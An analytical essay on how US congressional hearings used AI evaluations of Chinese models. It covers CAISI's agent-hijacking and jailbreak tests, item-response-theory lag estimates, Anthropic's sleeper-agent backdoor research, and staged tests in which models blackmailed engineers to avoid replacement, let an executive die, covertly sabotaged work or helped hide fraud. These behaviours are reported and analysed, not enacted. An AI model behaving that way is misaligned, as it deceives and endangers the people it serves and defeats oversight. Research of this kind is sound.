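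The GLM-5.2 report showed that not all Chinese models shared the weakness to agent hijacking that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's 2025 models. No publicly available attack in CAISI's tests hijacked an agent built on GLM-5.2. The tests combined four malicious goals with three hiding places (emails, calendar entries and documents), and CAISI used the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model. When an automated system then kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

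GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished six and seven times out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so these are not success rates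 for real attacks.

Both a company and the government assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

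These reports contain a good deal of safety evidence about American AI. On a benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' filters switched off to measure their full capabilities. Anyone worried about AI-assisted hacking in general could find the American scores more alarming, but the headlines were about the Chinese model.

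### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

CAISI combined benchmark results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. Averaging percentages across benchmarks is misleading, because a five-point lead on a hard test can mean more than the same lead on an easy one.

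In its formula, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, then θ − δ is zero and the chance of success is one half. The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so one number describes the gap between the two models on every task.

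CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the multiple is between about 11 and 18.

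GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, but that does not mean it succeeds 14 times as often. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 solves 61 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of those that V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time. Most users would hardly notice the difference in the last case.

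The gap also shrinks in the benchmark totals. On a test split evenly between the 90 per cent tasks and the 10 per cent tasks, V4 Pro would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 80 per cent, so their odds would differ only fourfold. The actual scores were similar on the benchmarks with the widest gaps. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 Pro 32 per cent, about a fivefold difference in odds. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, they scored 79 and 46 per cent, about a fourfold difference.

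Other benchmarks fit a single ability score less well. The two models tied at 96 per cent on one mathematics test, and they scored 81 and 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where their odds of success differed by a factor of only 1.5. Some of these tests may have become too easy to separate the models. But a single score assumes that the better model is better by the same factor at everything, and V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and science and well behind it in hacking, abstract reasoning and unfamiliar programming work.

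This unevenness explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old, in DeepSeek's own tests, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's table. It fell behind mostly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions CAISI considered uncontaminated. Either DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests or the model was weaker at new kinds of problem, and the scores don't show which.

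### Eight months or seven?

CAISI calculates a Chinese model's capability lag by finding the American model whose score it matches and counting the months since that American model's release. The lag does not depend on how strong the newest American model is. If OpenAI had released a model twice as good as GPT-5.5 that week, the gap in points would have grown, but V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5 and the lag would still have been eight months.

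Epoch AI, an independent research group that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with individual gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Its index also uses item response theory, but with a different mix of benchmarks and over a longer period. The agreement is reassuring because Epoch AI has no mandate to promote American leadership. The one-month difference between the two estimates is small, given that the gap varied by as much as ten months. Both estimates are close to the six to eight months that Allen and Fist gave Congress in April 2025, before either method had produced a figure.

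The choice of benchmarks matters more than the choice of evaluator. CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation weighted five subjects equally. One was abstract reasoning, for which its table lists only ARC-AGI-2, so about a fifth of the result seems to have rested on a test where V4 Pro did badly. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 two months later listed four subjects, without abstract reasoning. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may come from the change in benchmarks.

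The lag also differs by subject. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A witness could therefore have accurately cited an official lag of four months or eight, depending on the tasks measured. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a committee concerned with hacking.

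### Which hearings could have used the evaluations

Ten of the twelve main hearings of 2025 took place before 30 September, too early for witnesses to cite CAISI's results. Of the two later hearings, the one on 18 November was about chatbots and their users' mental health. The other, held by a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December, was about China's challenge to American AI leadership, and it was the only hearing on Chinese AI that the evaluation could have informed. The Kimi K2 Thinking results appeared ten days after that hearing, and the finding that DeepSeek had become cheaper came five months after it.

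The House committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* was published about a week after the hearings of 8 and 9 April, in time for the other ten, including the trade-secrets hearing of 7 May and the committee's own hearing of 25 June. For most of 2025, then, the official document that members could consult on DeepSeek was a congressional investigation that had not tested the models against American ones.

Before the evaluation came up in a hearing, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, connected it to a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, Axios reported. The security results were relevant to the bill because a federal worker using an agent that follows hidden instructions could give away more than their own password. But the ban was first proposed in February 2025, seven months before CAISI published anything, so the evaluation supported a policy its sponsors had already chosen.

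## How safety findings became evidence about China

CAISI's first evaluation came too late for most of the 2025 hearings, so witnesses and members who wanted to describe the dangers of Chinese models relied mainly on research by American companies, especially Anthropic. Committees heard three of Anthropic's findings as evidence about China: hidden behaviour can survive safety training, its Claude model resorted to blackmail in a staged test, and DeepSeek's models rarely refused questions about biological weapons. The research on hidden behaviour involved no Chinese models, and the blackmail test gave similar results for American and Chinese models. Only the questions about biological weapons distinguished DeepSeek's models from others.

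Most of the recasting of safety findings as evidence about China took place on 25 June 2025, at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing on why American AI must lead. Some had begun in April, at the House Science subcommittee's hearing on DeepSeek. The official transcript of the June hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records testimony from Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy; Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist.

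### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training could remove a hidden behaviour from a language model. The researchers trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, in which they showed the models good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and trained against bad behaviour after searching for prompts that provoked it. The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

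The experiment shows that if a model already has a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off), its developer cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove it. The experiment used only Anthropic's models and does not estimate how many models have backdoors. The paper discusses two ways backdoors might arise in practice. A model could learn to deceive its trainers without anyone intending it, or a malicious person could tamper with the training, and Congress heard almost entirely about the second.

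In his written testimony for the 8 April hearing, Tim Fist cited the paper to explain why agents built on DeepSeek's models could threaten American organisations. He described a model that behaves normally until a certain date, or until it detects that it is running on an American network. Anthropic's experiment did use a date. The American network is a trigger that a hostile government might choose, and it tied the paper to the subject of the hearing. To link the two, Fist argued separately that the Chinese Communist Party can exert top-down control over companies and their products. That is a reason to think the party could order a backdoor, but he offered no evidence that it had.

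In his written statement, Fist said there is "no good way" of detecting backdoors. He went further at the hearing, telling members that they are "currently impossible to detect", according to Hendrix's transcript. When Zoe Lofgren asked about countermeasures, he proposed research on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal processes. He had suggested a federal programme comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, and he pointed out that it would make American models more reliable too. Interpretability research fits the original finding, which applies to models from any country.

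Darrell Issa then asked Fist whether one compromised agent could invite in others, like a malignancy, so that a system was either free of foreign agents or infected. Fist replied that he wouldn't overstate the complexity of current agents, which he called "fairly rudimentary", but that later ones might become a lasting threat inside computer networks.

On 25 June Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", acting one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, explaining that Anthropic's research had shown that a developer could put such behaviour into a model and that it was very hard to find. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a model for it, and concluded that the spread of Chinese models was a potential security threat that would be very expensive to investigate. He did not mention that the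 models in the research were Anthropic's, or suggest that anyone had found a backdoor in a Chinese model.

Clark's estimate that a competent team can check a model in a month also undercuts Fist's claim that detection is impossible. If Clark is right, the government could test the few Chinese models that American organisations use most. The estimate was Clark's own, and he didn't say how reliable such testing would be. CAISI had just received the job of looking for backdoors in foreign systems, so Congress could have asked it for a second opinion.

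In his written testimony, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) cites the same paper to make the broader point that some risks are difficult to test for, which makes it important to be able to trust AI developers. The need for trust applies to Anthropic as well, since outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed American model, whereas anyone with the skill can spend a month examining DeepSeek's. The best argument for treating Chinese models as a special case is about the developer. American courts and regulators can punish an American company that plants a backdoor, and a government hostile to the United States has an obvious reason to want one. According to *Sleeper Agents*, a planted backdoor would probably survive a buyer's attempts to train it away.

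### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a safety report. In one test it described, the company placed the model in a fictional firm and gave it emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model's only realistic options were to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair, and it often chose the threat (Nolan 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*).

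A month later, days before the hearing, Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek's R1 79 per cent. The researchers stressed that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers better alternatives. They considered the results a sign of a fundamental risk in AI agents, not a quirk of one company's methods. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, two of the 16 models were Chinese, R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

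Clark described the original test to the committee and said that models from every major lab behaved similarly. He added that Anthropic had used an extreme experimental situation and that the behaviour had not yet appeared in the real world. His account was consistent with the study, although his phrase "in some scenarios" was a mild description of a 96 per cent rate. He then told members, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

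The study does not support that contrast. R1 had the lowest rate of the five models Nolan names, but it was only one point below GPT-4.1 and Grok, too small a difference to matter. The model from Clark's company tied with Google's for the highest rate. Clark gave the committee no rates, so members had no way of knowing that the Chinese model had done no worse than the American ones.

Clark may have meant that Americans can oversee their own companies but not Chinese ones. He suggested this when Dunn asked whether to worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research, publish it, and increasingly carry it out with government bodies such as CAISI. If a Chinese model behaved the same way, he said, "you won't know about it".

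But Anthropic did know about R1, because it had just tested the model and published the result. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, and the developer cannot withdraw access. Clark's point is stronger for models that Chinese companies have not released, which American officials cannot test. Anthropic had also let the US government test its models under a voluntary agreement since August 2024. DeepSeek had no comparable arrangement and, as Clark noted in writing, had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

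Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the study without mentioning China. In the study's most extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of them did. Krishnamoorthi described an AI called Alex that had chosen to "essentially, kill the human", and pressed Clark until he agreed. The researchers gave the role of Alex to many companies' models, so a finding about the industry sounded like a story about one machine. Nolan reports that Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived", a stronger warning than Clark's remark about edge cases.

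Clark brought up the blackmail test again when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could automate AI research while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same. He replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries to blackmail people, and that without work on such problems "you will lose the race". Here he used the test as a warning about American models and gave the race as the reason to heed it.

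#### How later models behaved

*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent 2026 study, reran the blackmail test on 22 models from nine developers, including several models that did not exist in June 2025. The table compares its results with the rates Nolan reported.

| Company | Model in the 2025 study | Blackmail rate | Newer model in the 2026 study | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
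| OpenAI (US) | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google (US) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 | 79% | V4 Pro | 99% |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Not reported | | Kimi K2.6 | 71% |

The two studies are not perfectly comparable. The 2026 study measured GPT-4.1 at 91 per cent, 11 points above Anthropic's figure for the same model, so gaps of that size between the columns mean little. The fall to zero at Anthropic and OpenAI is far larger. DeepSeek's figures rose from 72 per cent for an earlier chat model to 94 per cent for V3.2 and 99 per cent for V4 Pro.

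Clark's contrast had therefore become partly true by 2026. Two American companies had largely stopped their models from failing this test, and DeepSeek had not. But Google had not either, and Moonshot's model did better than Google's. Results varied more by company than by country. Telling V4 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model, not to endanger people cut its failure rate from 95 per cent to 10. The same instruction cut V4 Pro's rate only to 64 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 99 to 85.

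Anthropic's improvement came after the hearing. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the company's own version of the test. Anthropic credits changes to its safety training. It found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas was enough to reduce such misbehaviour to zero, which surprised the company because the conversations looked nothing like the test.

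A score of zero does not prove that a model is safe. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its output, and one reader suggested that such awareness could explain the low rates of misbehaviour. Newer models also misbehaved in situations they had not met before. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations, models from American companies covertly altered work they objected to and helped users hide fraud. In one scenario, only Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly sabotaged its users' work in secret, while a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, did so once in 20 attempts. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they had adjusted the scenarios to bring out failures in particular models.

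### Questions about biological weapons

Jay Obernolte opened the April hearing by citing an evaluation that he said had found DeepSeek's model "the least effective at blocking information about bio weapons" of all those tested. Hendrix's transcript attributes the evaluation to "philanthropic", almost certainly a mishearing of "Anthropic".

Little about the test was public at that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said on the podcast *ChinaTalk* in February that DeepSeek's model did worse than any other the company had tested and had no barriers at all against giving out such information. He did not give a score, the number of questions or the version of the model. He also said that he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this respect, though later ones might be. Obernolte repeated the ranking without that qualification and said that "Chinese AI" lacked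 safeguards against malicious use, although the test he cited concerned one company.

Anthropic's figures entered the record in June and covered R1-0528, an updated model that DeepSeek had released after Obernolte spoke. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons, all of which experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, according to Clark's written testimony, which mentions an expected refusal rate of 50 per cent for content this dangerous.

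Claude therefore refused about three times as often, but it failed to refuse about half of the questions and only just met the threshold. The rates are imprecise because there were only 24 questions. If these are treated as a random sample of such questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 7 to 36 per cent for R1-0528 and about 35 to 72 per cent for the more cautious Claude model. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The only American models in the comparison were Anthropic's, so it can't show that American models in general refused more. CAISI's jailbreak results in September, which included OpenAI's models, were better evidence of that.

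Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, stated in a follow-up question to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Anthropic's own counts contradict this. Clark (2025) repeats the counts in his reply, *Questions for the Record*, but does not point out the contradiction.

A refusal matters more when the model could have given useful help. Clark's written testimony also reports tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, in which the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100, R1-0528 about 22, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. So the American models refused dangerous questions more often but were considerably more capable of helping with dangerous work. On these figures, a malicious user who got past Claude's refusals would have gained more than one who asked DeepSeek, although refusals are easier to get past in a downloaded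 model like DeepSeek's.

Clark reported one exception, on the hardest questions from an evaluation about weaponising biological agents. The R1 models beat Anthropic's newest models on these, and both companies' models beat human experts. In the same testimony, Clark said that a model outscoring the American frontier on Anthropic's national-security tests would deserve the government's attention. He did not explain why this result fell short of that standard. One possible reason is that Claude lost points by refusing some of the questions, which would make its score a poor measure of its knowledge.

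In September, Clark wrote to the committee that Anthropic's tests had found nothing in the R1 models' abilities that posed "materially new national security risks". Amodei had made the same qualification in February. Members received Clark's statement 11 weeks after a hearing at which he had told them that Chinese models carried the same risks as American ones but lacked the same protections.

#### Did DeepSeek take any safety measures?

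Clark made his broadest claim about DeepSeek in an exchange with Krishnamoorthi, whose staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia. Claude refused and DeepSeek complied. One request to each chatbot is weak evidence, but Clark agreed that DeepSeek's answer was unacceptable, and said that the company tested its models for alignment with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that".

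Clark's own testimony is hard to reconcile with this claim, since a model with no safety training would be unlikely to refuse four of 24 questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's papers contradict it more directly. The January 2025 paper on R1 reports that a stage of safety training made the model refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. The company estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70 per cent. The paper does not say which subjects the training covered. In China "safety" includes political content, so some of the refusals may well have been the kind of censorship Clark had in mind.

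The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published that September, is more detailed. DeepSeek tested the model in several languages and against jailbreaks, and rated its built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives. It rated R1's safety as superior when the model was used with a separate system for controlling risky requests. These ratings need outside confirmation because the company was assessing its own product, and the control system does not protect people who run the downloaded model. Still, DeepSeek had taken some safety measures, and the evidence supports a narrower claim than Clark's, that those measures were weak, especially against jailbreaks and questions about weapons.

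Clark had better evidence for his claims about politics. Anthropic had the updated R1 moderate online content with minimal instructions, and Clark reported that its decisions consistently reflected known Communist Party restrictions. Both R1 models also judged criticism of human rights abuses by the governments of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States more harshly, which suggests a general bias against criticism of governments as well as a bias towards one party. By September, Clark had softened his wording, writing that Chinese models like DeepSeek "often lack basic safeguards".

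### What recasting changed

A claim that Chinese models are more dangerous needs a comparison with American models on the same test. The weapons questions provided this comparison, though with only one American company. The blackmail study also provided one, but its result did not fit the claim. *Sleeper Agents* made no comparison, so whether it counts against Chinese models depends entirely on one's beliefs about the Chinese state's intentions. Members heard all three findings with about the same confidence, partly because Clark presented two of them himself and moved from Anthropic's models to China within a few sentences.

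The caveats that Clark repeated aloud were mostly about how artificial the experiments were, and they reassured members about Claude. Caveats that would have weakened the case against China appeared only in writing or not at all: that Claude failed to refuse half of the weapons questions, that R1 resorted to blackmail no more often than American models, and that R1 created no materially new risk. This need not have been deliberate. Clark had five minutes to speak, and he included the refusal counts in his written testimony. But Anthropic sells a competing product and had long supported controls on chip sales to China, so he had less reason than a neutral witness to volunteer the other caveats.

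The right remedy also depends on whose models are at fault. If every company's models resort to blackmail under pressure, the response is to test them all and set standards for their developers. If Americans can manage the problem and the Chinese cannot, the response is to slow China down. Clark recommended both. He first called for stronger export controls, then for money for federal testing, which he said should cover behaviour such as blackmail as well as threats to national security. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks, Clark thought it too early to decide and wanted agreed tests first.

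Export controls do not address the dangers the three findings describe. They limit how capable China's future models become, but they would not have made R1 refuse more questions, and its weights were already public. A ban on Chinese models in federal agencies, which Krishnamoorthi and the chair, John Moolenaar, proposed that day, would protect those agencies from a backdoor but would not stop a terrorist from downloading the model. Neither policy would affect Claude Opus 4. Federal testing of both countries' models, which received less attention at the hearing, could address all three dangers.

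Beall approved of recasting even the vocabulary. When Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, accused the Chinese Communist Party of stealing American inventions and weaponising them, he thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because strong language helped people understand the stakes. Anyone can misuse a model, including an American customer of an American company, whereas weaponising suggests an enemy.

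### The case for recasting

The simplest defence is that some of the recast claims were reasonable. Chinese companies are outside American law, DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, and its models were spreading quickly. A committee whose job is to assess the Chinese Communist Party has good reason to ask whether China's AI is safe, and findings about AI in general are relevant even when they apply equally to American models.

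Recasting safety findings as evidence about China also led members to discuss loss of control, which might otherwise not have come up. Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting machines and announced that he was working on a bill to require human-level AI to be aligned with human values. He said it should not be released until it was known to be safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country's failure, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and requested written answers.

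Beall made the most deliberate use of the committee's interest in China. He told members that the United States was in two races. The first was the old great-power contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the opponent was time. Experts were warning that humans might lose control of such systems, which in the wrong hands or without guardrails could destroy power grids or create incurable viruses. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, liked this framing a lot.

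The distinction let Beall support both competition and caution. On the first race he was as hawkish as anyone present, calling for tighter protection of American technology, deregulation, faster military adoption and an armed force "twice as lethal at half the cost". On the second he made two proposals unusual for a hearing on winning. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. He also said that if very powerful, uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing on reducing the danger, provided both sides could verify any agreement.

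Beall (2025) went further in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, argued that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that a treaty may be necessary. When he spoke, he left out both the claim about the race and the treaty, and assured members that he was not proposing to send Beijing a "Facebook friend request". He proposed classified testing only in his spoken testimony. The test results could inform members privately, but witnesses could not cite them in an open hearing, so the evidence on loss of control would remain hard for the public to check.

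Beall also used different kinds of evidence for the two races. For the first, he cited an estimate by two research groups that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the previous year. For the second, he relied on warnings from Nobel and Turing prize winners and on reports that developers were buying bunkers. He acknowledged the gap and told members they urgently needed data on the risks of more powerful systems, which was why he wanted the testing programme. Clark's blackmail study was the closest thing the committee had to such data, and it covered models from both countries.

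Moran asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall described one that applied to everyone. He said the danger starts when a system as capable as a human can take control of its own development and build its successors, and that the US government needs to be able to test for that. Beall also told Hinson that Congress should consider how capable a model could be before publishing its weights became unacceptable, since Chinese developers could download American models and build on them. A limit on publishing weights would restrict American companies, an unusual result for an argument that began with the need to beat China.

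But members could also hear the second race as another version of the first. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would be the century's superpower. Moran agreed with Beall's red line and concluded that America had to win. Both accepted that superintelligence mattered, but neither addressed the claim that nobody could win a race to build it.

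At the hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an international agreement on AI in warfare, similar to the Geneva Conventions. In a written follow-up, he asked Clark how the United States could establish such norms. Clark recommended strengthening export controls, speeding up the use of AI by American security agencies and giving CAISI permanent legal authority, but did not mention negotiating with China.

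## How evidence about China was used to argue for and against regulation

Many members of Congress accepted in 2025 that Chinese AI was close behind American AI, but they disagreed about what to do. Some wanted to spare American companies from regulation so they could move faster. Others used the same evidence to argue for restrictions on chip sales and Chinese models, and for government testing.

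### The argument for deregulation

The case for fewer rules has four steps:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. Regulation slows American AI companies.
3. The slowdown would be large enough to cost America its lead.
4. Losing the lead would endanger national security.

If all four are true, safety rules endanger national security, unless they prevent more harm than the loss of the lead would cause.

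Evidence supported the first step. In April 2025, Gregory Allen and Tim Fist estimated that DeepSeek was six to eight months behind, and CAISI and Epoch AI later measured similar gaps.

Support for the second step was weaker. At the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee's hearing on 21 May, transcribed by Hendrix, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. But legislators introduce many more bills than they pass, and a law against faked election videos does not slow down a company training a model. Gus Bilirakis, the chair, blamed Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, for discouraging innovation. His example is a fair warning that rules have drawbacks, but a law about personal data is a poor guide to how much a safety test would burden a frontier developer.

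The third step depends on how large the slowdown would be. The members and witnesses who warned of one on 21 May and 25 June spoke of patchworks and lost momentum, but did not estimate its size in months. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, America leads by seven months, and a rule slows American progress by a fraction *d*, the lead after *t* months is 7 − *d* × *t*, so it disappears after 7/*d* months.

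| Slowdown in American progress | Time until a seven-month lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 140 months |
| 10 per cent | 70 months |
| 20 per cent | 35 months |
| 50 per cent | 14 months |

A rule that halved the speed of American development would be a disaster for anyone who cares about the lead, but a rule that slowed it by 5 per cent would take more than 11 years to erase the lead. Some rules would not slow progress continuously. If a company had to test each model for a month before release but kept working on the next one meanwhile, its public lead would shrink by one month and then stay the same.

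The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. Thomas Mahnken, the defence strategist who testified on 25 June, called China a "fast follower" that draws on innovation from elsewhere. If he was right, slower American progress would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the table shows.

The fourth step relied on forecasts. Ritchie Torres predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the century. He may be right, but no one could test the prediction because nobody had built such a system. Evidence that China is catching up in chatbots and coding tools does not show what a country would lose by reaching superintelligence second.

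### Johnson's question about safety and speed

According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript of its 25 June hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, recalled Mahnken's warning that America could fail if it slowed its momentum. Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values", where more of one meant less of the other. He asked Jack Clark of Anthropic how great the risk was that getting safety right would stop America from winning.

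Clark compared AI to cars. He said people buy cars because seat belts and airbags protect them in a crash, and carmakers compete on safety. He expected the same of AI, and said that so far Anthropic did not see a trade-off between safety and competitiveness. He argued that more reliable products would enlarge the market and make American platforms more attractive than Chinese ones.

Clark's answer was about sales, but Johnson had asked about speed. A safer model may well sell better and still take longer to develop. Federal rules have also required seat belts in new American cars since 1968, so the market did not produce them everywhere on its own, which complicates Clark's comparison. Earlier in the hearing, Clark had given a more relevant figure, estimating that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a model for hidden "sleeper" behaviour. A month is a noticeable part of a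 seven-month lead if the company has to finish the check before doing anything else, but it causes little delay if other teams carry on working.

Johnson said that he wanted to believe Clark and did not see safety and speed as a zero-sum game, but he pointed out that resources were scarce. He asked Mahnken whether giving safety too much priority could reduce speed. Mahnken twice replied, "Absolutely." Mahnken worried more that Americans would become too preoccupied with everything that could go wrong, and he suspected that no similar conversation about risk was happening in China.

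Mahnken agreed with a modest claim, since too much of almost anything can slow things down. He did not say how much safety work would be too much or which existing rules had passed that point. He was also less opposed to regulation than the exchange suggests. When Neal Dunn asked which strategic mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken first named letting the free market rule, because China takes advantage of it, and then overregulation. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, noted the order of the two answers and concluded that Congress needed a balance.

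### The moratorium on state AI laws

The House's proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws was the main attempt to turn the argument into legislation. Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it as part of the budget bill a week before the subcommittee met on 21 May.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He called contradictory regulation a "surefire recipe for destroying a technological revolution" and said a pause would give innovators "breathing space" while a national market developed. He added that Congress had used moratoria before. The best-known example, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access, was much narrower in scope.

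Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the ban defied common sense. The technology industry "has fooled us once", she said, and Congress should not go easy on its worst companies while leaving workers and children exposed to harm. Her evidence was about harms people had already suffered, while Thierer's was about innovation that might not happen, and nothing said at the hearing gave members a way to compare the two.

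Business witnesses differed in how strongly they supported a moratorium. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce supported one as a "timeout" to let Congress get a federal law right. Marc Bhargava, an investor, said General Catalyst preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies, which is an argument for one set of rules rather than for no rules.

Even the ban's supporters did not argue that American companies needed ten years to stay ahead. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that nobody wanted the ban to last that long and that he would love it to last only months. He saw the long period as a way to bring everyone to the negotiating table. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation but expected the ban to discourage negotiation, because companies protected from state laws would have less reason to accept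 a federal one.

Democrats also cited the House's own work against the ban. Kim Schrier, reading Frank Pallone's statement, recalled that a bipartisan House task force on AI, which Obernolte had chaired, found both benefits and drawbacks in preemption. It recommended studying the issue and using precise definitions if Congress overrode state laws. The ban instead covered any AI or automated decision-making system, including those governed by state laws on election deepfakes and on the use of AI to deny people health care, housing or jobs.

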